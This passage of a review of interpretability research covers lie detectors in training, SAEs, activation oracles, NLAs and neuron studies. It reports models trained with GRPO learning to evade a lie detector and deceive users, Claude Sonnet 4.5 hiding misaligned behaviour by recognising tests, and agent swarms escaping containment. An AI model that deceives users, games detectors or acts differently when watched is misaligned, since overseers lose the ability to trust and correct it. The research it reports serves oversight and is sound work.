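The researchers compared DPO and GRPO. In DPO, a model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the differences in their scores, so it can discover which lies earn a high score.

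| Method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the trained model deceived users in over 85% of answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, but was mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90%. With DPO, deception rose more gradually as the detector caught fewer lies, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

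The third condition was how closely training kept the model to an earlier, more honest version of itself. GRPO maximises

*reward − β × distance from the earlier model*

With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a high *β* brought deception close to zero, while a *β* below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. A high *β* also limits what else the model can learn, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers are using lower and lower values to train reasoning models.

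Developers can catch more lies by accepting more false alarms. In these experiments, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% raised the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91%. That is a good tradeoff during training, where a false alarm only means that an expensive evaluator checks an honest answer.

Even the honest results may not hold under other conditions. With a good detector, few undetected lies remained in the data, and the reward model that scored the answers did not learn to favour them. Deception generally increased with a more powerful reward model. The starting model had also been trained to be honest before the experiment. The dataset had no measure of how helpful an answer was, so the experiment can't show whether honesty weakened the model's other abilities.

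These results also show that Prasad and colleagues' use of a frozen copy does not guarantee that a model won't learn to evade the probes. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read only the original model's activations, and GRPO still produced models that evaded it. A frozen copy prevents a model from evading a probe by changing its own activations, but the model can still learn to produce text that the probe misclassifies. Prasad and colleagues may have succeeded because correcting the mistakes was easier than evading the probes, and they acknowledge that this could change with more training.

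If expensive evaluators checked every example, no lie would earn extra reward. The lie detector is meant to reduce the number of expensive labels needed, and Cundy and Gleave found that it does, provided that the model doesn't adapt to it.

### Training or audits

Many people who work on AI safety think developers should never use interpretability in training, and some call doing so "the most forbidden technique". Their main argument is that it could make audits unreliable. Ordinary training gives a model no feedback on how its thoughts look to an interpretability tool, so even a very capable deceptive model might not know how to hide them. If developers train against the tool, they lose this advantage and may end up with a dangerous model that passes the audit.

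Those who want to use interpretability tools in training reply that an audit comes too late. It can show that a model is deceptive, but not how to build one that isn't, and if one company holds its model back, a less careful competitor may release a similar one. A tool used early in training only has to catch a model that is still bad at deception, so training could steer the model away from deception before it learns to fool the tool. This argument depends on the tool working from the start. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that training with a weak detector could instead reward the first lies that get past it.

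Goodfire has received much of the recent criticism because it is developing these methods commercially. Neel Nanda defended research on them in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda doesn't know whether using internals to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to research the question. Nanda sees no imminent risk or benefit because the methods are so hard to fit into companies' training systems.

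Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, partly defends using model internals in training in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees with the critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz about straightforward uses in language models, but thinks the general idea deserves study because human brains seem to do something similar. People feel good when they believe a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs as well as to what a person sees and hears.

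The usual compromise is to train with one set of detectors and keep another set for audits. Cundy and Gleave recommend using these held-out detectors to check whether a model has adapted to the one used in training. Goodfire suggests dividing the tools by how much compute they use. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as probes and SAEs, because they run on every example. An audit happens once, so it can use much slower tools, such as activation oracles or AI investigators.

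Held-out detectors help only if they fail in different cases from the training detectors. Goodfire acknowledges that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the tools can be. If a model learns to represent deception in a way that breaks those assumptions, both sets of detectors could miss it.

Developers can also wear out a held-out detector without ever putting it in the reward. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and that the detector misses 20% of deceptive models and never gives a false alarm. If the developer discards each model that fails and starts again, the chance that the first model to pass is deceptive is

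*(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%*

This is a large improvement on 10%, as long as each new run is independent of the earlier results. A developer who keeps adjusting the training after each alarm until the alarms stop may be selecting for the kinds of deception that the detector misses. Developers could limit this risk by fixing the underlying fault they find, recording how often they consult the detector, and keeping at least one other detector that they use only before release.

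## Testing whether an explanation is true

Developers need to know whether an interpretability tool's reports are true, whether they use the tool in training or keep it for audits. They can seldom look up the answer, but they can run five checks. Does the tool beat a simple baseline? Does the explanation predict what the model does when the input changes? Does changing the activations have the effect that the explanation predicts? Does a different method reach the same conclusion? Does the tool give a negative result on a control model that lacks the property being tested for?

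### One explanation, five checks

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a mistake that the open model Gemma-3-27B made when a user asked it to explain an animation script. The script picked random numbers with this function:

*randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min*

Here *random* is at least 0 and less than 1, and *floor* rounds down. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 answers. The proposed explanation is that Gemma's answers were based on the names "max" and "min" instead of the arithmetic.

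When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This is strong evidence that the names trigger the mistake, because the function does the same thing whatever its parameters are called. The researchers report only these prompt edits, but an auditor could run all five checks on this case.

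| Check | What to do | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ask a language model that sees only the transcript why Gemma made the mistake | It gives the same explanation, so the interpretability tool added nothing |
| Changed input | Rename the parameters | The mistake stays as common |
| Intervention | Save the activations at "a" and "b" in the renamed script and patch them in at "max" and "min" | The mistake remains, or patching unrelated tokens removes it just as well |
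| Second method | Trace an attribution graph back from the wrong answer | The main path does not pass through the names |
| Control | Run the tool on a model that reads the script correctly | The tool still reports that the names misled the model |

The baseline check tests the tool more than the explanation. A programmer might guess this explanation from the code, so it could be true without being a reason to use the tool. The prompt edits show which part of the prompt mattered but not what Gemma did with it, which the intervention would help show.

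### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the baseline check on SAEs. They reasoned that if SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few features should ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary linear probe.

The task was to recognise when a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted to do something harmful. Some harmful prompts were disguised with jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question. The final test used datasets and disguises that were not in the training data.

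The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this final test. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features fit it well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the unfamiliar prompts when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

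The team could not tell whether its SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts. In the second case, even a perfect SAE might perform worse than a probe. Other groups had also reported negative results. The team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set alone contained questions. The team corrected this before training the final probes, so the linear probe's score is partly due to the SAE. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could detect such faults about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports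 that promising SAE results in that research kept disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. Beating a baseline that nobody has tried to improve is therefore weak evidence for a tool.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers also judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and how easily people or language models can describe their features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested whether good scores on these measures mean that an SAE has found the right features.

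Researchers tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. If SAEs trained on real models have the same bias, they may miss a concept that matters only in rare situations, which is often what an auditor is looking for.

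Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with control SAEs, which were trained with some parts kept at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions of features fit | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
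| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row shows why the intervention check needs a random control. An edit can work as intended even when the features behind it are partly random, so a successful intervention is weak evidence about a feature unless the control does worse.

These controls were not entirely random, because the rest of each SAE still learned. One version also let each feature's direction move until its cosine similarity to the starting direction fell to 0.8. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature:

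*√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6*

That is a very close match in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions usually have a similarity of about 0.02. The study therefore shows that the usual scores aren't enough to validate an SAE, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing.

### False details in NLA descriptions

An NLA's claims about what a model thinks are hard to check, but its claims about the text the model is reading can easily be checked against that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the text from an NLA's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and check them. Many were false, and the proportion of false claims stayed about the same throughout the NLA's training.

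The descriptions' claims about themes were more often true than their claims about names, quotations and other details. Even the false claims usually had some connection to the text. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention.

Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, which supports the researchers' habit of looking for recurring themes. A repeated claim can still be false, because neighbouring activations are similar and could cause the verbaliser to make the same error. No one has shown that these patterns hold for claims about a model's motives.

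Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the reconstructor's rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. A good reconstruction score can't show this either, as Denamganaï proves with an argument about relabelling. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "reward" when the activation represented a penalty, and the reconstructor always swapped the word back. The score would be perfect, but the description would mislead human readers.

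Denamganaï then measured how much a reader can learn from a description. A language model read the NLA's description of one activation and had to pick the true account of a conversation from up to nine. The others were near-copies with one or two claims changed. Wording alone can give away the answer, so each reader repeated the test with a description from an unrelated conversation. The gain from the right description is

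*gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)*

The score is the share of false accounts that the reader ranks below the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.563 to 0.615, which is 12% of the possible gain. The figure was 26% for Gemma-3-12B and almost 100% for a reader with the transcript. When the false accounts came from other conversations, Qwen's score was 0.857. The descriptions conveyed what a conversation was about, but few of the details. The test may understate what a careful auditor would learn, because it used a single token per conversation and readers couldn't look for repeated claims.

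Other methods support the themes of NLA descriptions more than the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally agreed with the descriptions, but they were broader than the descriptions' claims, and both methods use the same activations. Interventions had mixed success. Steering Opus 4.6 with the "rabbit" to "mouse" edit changed its planned rhyme only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

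### Restating the text

A verbaliser might work out from an activation what text the model was reading, then describe that text or reason about it using the verbaliser's own knowledge. This is called text inversion. The description could sound like the model's private thoughts but contain only what a reader could work out from the transcript. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word, though they are too short to reproduce a long text.

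A good control keeps the text the same and changes the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied this control to models that had each learned to hide one word, either "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave all three the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and used a verbaliser trained only on the original model. Across four base models, the descriptions named the right word at 12–25% of the tokens in these prompts and one of the wrong words at no more than 2.8%. Neither the text nor the verbaliser's knowledge could explain the difference, so the word must have come from the activations.

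A description can omit information that is in the activation. In Denamganaï's hint test, the linear probe could detect whether a hint had caused an answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Readers could sometimes guess whether the hint had caused the answer if they knew which answers were correct. Once Denamganaï removed that shortcut, they recovered little from the descriptions.

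A tool can also fail the control check because of how people use its output. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues examined prompts in which a model must protect an access code from attackers. A judge classified 68–86% of the tool's descriptions as about the attack, but these were no more common inside the attack than outside it. The instruction to guard the code had already put the subject in the model's activations, so an alarm based on these descriptions would go off even when nobody was attacking.

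### How sure is an activation oracle?

Activation oracles answer in plain sentences even when they have read nothing useful from the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) looks for a confidence score that auditors could trust. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

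The test covered four oracles on models that each hide one of 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The oracles received only activations. Without those, their input would have been the same for every word, and they could have been right at most one time in 20. The AUROC in the table measures how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | AUROC |
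|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Share of 20 repeated answers that agree | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the chosen word from a list of all 20 | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were right. Another gave 100% confidence for both a correct and an incorrect answer when the secret word was "blue". Repeated sampling gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

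Giving the oracle a list of candidates helped because its open-ended answers were often generic, such as "secret" or "password". With a list, it could often pick out the right word even when it had failed to write it. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list, but can ask the question 20 times and reasonably start by checking the most common answers. A common answer can still be wrong, since an oracle can make the same mistake 20 times.

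### Blind spots from fine-tuning

An oracle may be unable to report something it has read. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a hidden word, such as "leaf", without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from different copies. The oracles trained on the "leaf" model were the worst at reading it.

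| Source of the oracle's training activations | Hidden word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A linear probe could still find the word in the oracle's own late layers. Undoing the fine-tuning in some of the oracle's middle layers made it more likely to name the word. Presumably the word was in the background of every training example but was rarely the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. On a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf".

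An auditor who fine-tunes an oracle on a suspect model could therefore make the oracle unable to detect what they are looking for. A second oracle trained on the original model would reduce this risk, and so would a probe if the auditor has a concept in mind. The evidence covers only one small model and five words, and the effect was weaker for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. Training on the suspect model does not always cause this problem. In the auditing game with the planted objective, the NLA that helped find that objective had started from a copy of the audited model.

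### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In August 2026 Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used the changed-input check to build a large test of interpretability tools. They collected answers from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, mostly to prompts from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 read 30 answers to each prompt and looked for unexpected behaviour, such as the mistake about *randomNum*. It then edited the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 new answers to each version.

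The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were plausible because Opus had chosen those edits to test. The labels come from measured behaviour, so they don't require the guesses about a model's beliefs that make deception hard to label.

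Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one tool up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because either would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. A tool that explains the behaviour should improve the predictions.

The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. These are the AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

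| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings.

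Opus acted on the tools' output, unlike some of the agents in AuditBench. Each tool changed Opus's verdict on roughly 10% of claims, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that one caused the other. The NLA's output included such a link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, which led the predictor to conclude that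 the default did not matter. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

These tools have done better in auditing games, perhaps because a planted flaw often puts a concept in the activations that didn't come from the prompt. A hidden word, for example, stands out because the prompt doesn't contain it. When an ordinary prompt causes odd behaviour, the auditor can already read the text that caused it, and the difficulty is working out which part mattered.

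Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also ran a baseline for what defenders of NLAs could call their main use, which is suggesting explanations for researchers to test in other ways. They described four behaviours that NLAs had helped explain, including the replies in the wrong language, and asked two older Claude models for five possible causes of each. For every behaviour, each model included the NLA's suggested cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models. The NLA also gave a reason to prefer one cause, which a list of guesses does not. Still, the result weakens the argument that anyone needed an NLA to think of these causes.

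The test covers only behaviours that someone can explain by editing a prompt, so the tools aren't needed for them. Auditors most want the tools for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested changed a model's decision. The tools might do better on those questions, but their failure on cases with measurable answers is a reason to trust them less where nobody can check. The test left out attribution graphs, steering and patching, so its result doesn't extend to them.

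## What work on present models does for later tools

Interpretability researchers mostly study models that developers will soon replace. The attribution graph from Dallas to Texas to Austin describes Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, and hardly anyone still needs to know how that model finds a state capital. The value of such work for later models depends on what researchers can reuse from it.

A finding about one model, such as which neuron promotes the word "John", usually stops being useful when the model is replaced, but methods last longer. Soon after Anthropic published the J-lens, other researchers changed how it traces effects back through the layers, to make it more faithful in the early ones. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a further version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each cluster, and combines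 the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer, so anyone who uses the J-lens can swap it in.

Test cases can also outlast the tools first used on them. Human teams played the auditing game with the planted objective in 2025, and AI agents played the same game in 2026 with an NLA, which the human teams did not have.

General laws would be the most useful, because they would hold for models that nobody has built yet. Anthropic's 2023 *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* offered one candidate, reporting that learned features were largely universal across models, so lessons from one might apply to others. Superposition was a more influential candidate, but researchers now disagree about how much it explains.

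### Full understanding or measurable progress

The most ambitious plan is to reverse-engineer a whole model. Elhage and colleagues compared this in 2021 to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it might help people anticipate the safety problems of future models. The plan's main attraction is that a full account of a model would also cover faults nobody had thought of, whereas a probe for deception only helps someone who already suspects deception.

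In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described the goal as an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching that goal within 5–10 years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. That looks distant, since its own auditing agent found the planted objective in at most 15% of runs in 2026. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, of which 30 million would be about 3%.

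Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped full reverse-engineering as its main aim in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a post by the team, proposes working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress with experiments. The team's own work on SAEs, which took up most of 2024, helped persuade it to change. The researchers spent months improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations, but Nanda doesn't think they learned much from it. They learned more once they asked what SAEs were useful for. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

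The other was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a simple steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This didn't require a detailed account of the model, and SAEs did no better than the subtraction.

The team wants full reverse-engineering to be one bet among many. It thinks networks have some legible structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that the field has made little progress in understanding.

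Critics think the pragmatic approach will completely displace research aimed at understanding models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability research takes more resources than black-box research but has to beat black-box baselines, so work survives if it beats them, whether or not it explains anything. It argues that NLAs fail both as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and as monitoring tools, because the verbaliser can invent the thoughts that people want to monitor.

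The selection effect is real, but researchers who aim only for understanding also need a way to distinguish understanding from a plausible story. SAEs with partly random components scored almost as well as trained ones on the usual measures, so researchers could not use those measures to tell the two apart. A proxy task can be any prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong, and it doesn't have to be a benchmark for a product.

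A better objection is that valuable research can take a long time to show results. Newton could not have said what mechanics would be used for, and a ten-year project will look like a failure at every early check. The Google DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended research. It claims only that such research already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it.

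Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the previous year had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

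Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work now needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes white-box monitoring more urgent. Incidents such as the attacks on real systems also need to be investigated, and the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Two laboratories changing course is good evidence about which work they find useful now, but much weaker evidence about whether full understanding is possible. One argument that full understanding may be easier than expected came out while Anthropic was changing its priorities.

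### Are concepts mixed up in neurons?

To study a model in parts, researchers have to decide what the parts are. Neurons were the obvious choice, and in early image models they were often easy to interpret. For example, a neuron that detected cars responded to wheels below the car. But some neurons were polysemantic: they responded to things that seemed unrelated. A well-known example in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

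Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding of language models. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The usual explanation was superposition, in which concepts overlap in the same neurons. Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate these concepts before studying them.

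Nick Cammarata helped find the original evidence at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that the field, himself included, had misread it. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another well-known example, InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

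Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things. The first experiment is a strong argument about InceptionV1 because it changes the architecture, the suspected cause, while keeping the size and data fixed, though it depends on his judgement of what counts as interpretable.

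Cammarata's evidence on language models is more preliminary. He looks separately at a neuron's positive and negative activations, or "poles". In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched this happen would see one job spreading to related patterns, though the final list of texts alone might suggest two jobs. Cammarata accepts that the number is rough and is more interested in why things share a neuron.

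Other researchers have tried to avoid this judgement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can trace a model's computations through MLP neurons about as sparsely as through SAE features. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of only at what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. By this standard, the neuron that promotes "John" for both the Gospel and the password cracker is doing one thing, although its two uses are unrelated. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved them to most other layers. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

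In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons matter at once. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, but the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

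inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has roughly 35 times as many neurons:

*35 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20*

A larger model may therefore be proportionally cleaner but still take much more work to explain. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. The later measurements address part of this criticism, but even a correct description of every neuron would not explain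 how thousands of them together produce a decision.

Neurons are already useful for some practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Commercial interest is also growing. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

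If Cammarata is right, much of the field spent years working around superposition as if it were a general law, when the evidence for it came partly from the defects of one image model. Some methods would still work, because they don't depend on superposition. For example, researchers can delete a unit or have a language model describe it, whether the unit is a neuron or an SAE feature.

### What may not carry over

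testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the neuron results apply to models with unpublished architectures. The post still expects some of them to transfer, perhaps until developers adopt fully recurrent designs, which carry an internal state from each step to the next. Other changes could matter even if the architecture stays the same.

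Long chains of thought are already hard to analyze with interpretability tools. An attribution graph explains one output token, but an agent's decision may depend on something it wrote 20,000 tokens earlier. At about 500 tokens per description, an NLA would need about 10 million tokens to describe those 20,000 tokens at a single layer. Investigators of the Mythos 5 incidents mostly worked at a coarser level, restarting the model partway through and editing what it had read. That method should work on any model that keeps a readable record, regardless of how the model works internally.

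Future models may keep no written record of their reasoning if they reason in vectors instead of words. Those vectors would not have to correspond to words in the vocabulary, so the J-lens might return lists that mean little. A probe could still read them, but its builders could no longer label training examples by finding cases where the model writes that it intends to deceive, which is one of the safer ways to label them. The Google DeepMind team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but hard to study productively because nobody knows what the models will look like.

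Systems of many agents are also difficult to audit, because current tools mostly examine one model at a time. Suppose one agent summarises a server's records and leaves out a warning that the server belongs to a hospital. A second agent reads the summary and shuts the server down. Even a perfect deception probe would detect no deception in the second agent, because that agent believes the summary. Investigators would need the activations of the first agent, which another company might own, and a record of which messages influenced which actions. MIT Technology Review reported that swarms of agents had escaped containment and caused disruption on the public internet in 2026.

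Interpretability tools may have the most trouble with a model that uses concepts people don't have, because researchers choose a probe's labels and a verbaliser describes activations in ordinary language. AI systems already find patterns in DNA and protein sequences that people struggle to understand. In Cammarata's image models, one car neuron divides into neurons for particular cars as the network grows, so a much larger network might make distinctions that nobody has named. A verbaliser would probably describe such a neuron with the nearest familiar word, and the description would seem correct even though it missed the distinction.

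### Choosing a proxy task

Researchers cannot test a tool on models that don't exist, so they need a task on current models that resembles the future one. Nanda's team starts with the eventual goal, which it calls a North Star, and looks for a proxy task that researchers can measure today. Success on a good proxy would convince them that they were closer to the goal. Lower reconstruction error for SAEs was a poor proxy, because nobody could say how low the error had to be or what reaching that level would let researchers do.

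| Eventual goal | Proxy task today | Sign that the proxy has stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| See how a model acts when it does not suspect a test | Steer a model whose behaviour outside tests is known | Steering changes behaviour by adding some other concept |
| Find a hidden objective | Play an auditing game | Auditors win by searching for the planted documents |
| Catch deception that a model never writes down | Detect lies with reliable labels | The detector works only when the model admits the lie in its reasoning |
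| Understand a model that knows more than its overseers | Let a weaker model, and no person, read a current model's outputs | The weaker model understands the outputs without the tool |

Once they have a task, the researchers try the easiest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develop something new only if these fail. This keeps them from spending a year on something that a well-written prompt could do.

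Sometimes researchers explore before they have a task to test their findings on. Nanda's team read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3, looking for anything strange. In work like this, the researchers explore whatever interests them for a fixed period, usually two weeks, then look for a measurable task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, then should move on. Lindsey's team at Anthropic relies less on such tasks while it explores and uses them mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind's researchers think this approach has worked unusually well for that team but would be risky for most others.

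If a sensible method fails on a good task at the two-week check, the researchers should keep the task and try another method. If a method succeeds for a reason that won't apply to later models, as when auditors find planted documents by searching for them, the researchers should replace the task, however good the scores are. Some work, such as developing a new architecture, takes longer than two weeks, and the team allows more time for it.

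### Automating the research

People can't interpret a whole model by hand. Shone and Dunlap studied unlearning in models with about 460,000 neurons each. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need almost 77,000 hours to interpret one of these models, or 38 years of full-time work.

AI agents can do much of this. In 2023, OpenAI had language models describe neurons, but found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable even by its most generous measure. Tigges and colleagues used agents that could also run experiments. To test the agents' descriptions, they had a second model judge from the description alone whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. They also removed a neuron, had a model guess its strong activations token by token from the description, and inserted the guesses in their place. This repaired 73% of the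 damage that the method could have repaired. Models also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic*. The description "ships" would separate the neuron's texts from random web pages very well, and would fail only on stories about other ships. The tests that require guessing the activations or writing new texts are harder to pass with a vague description.

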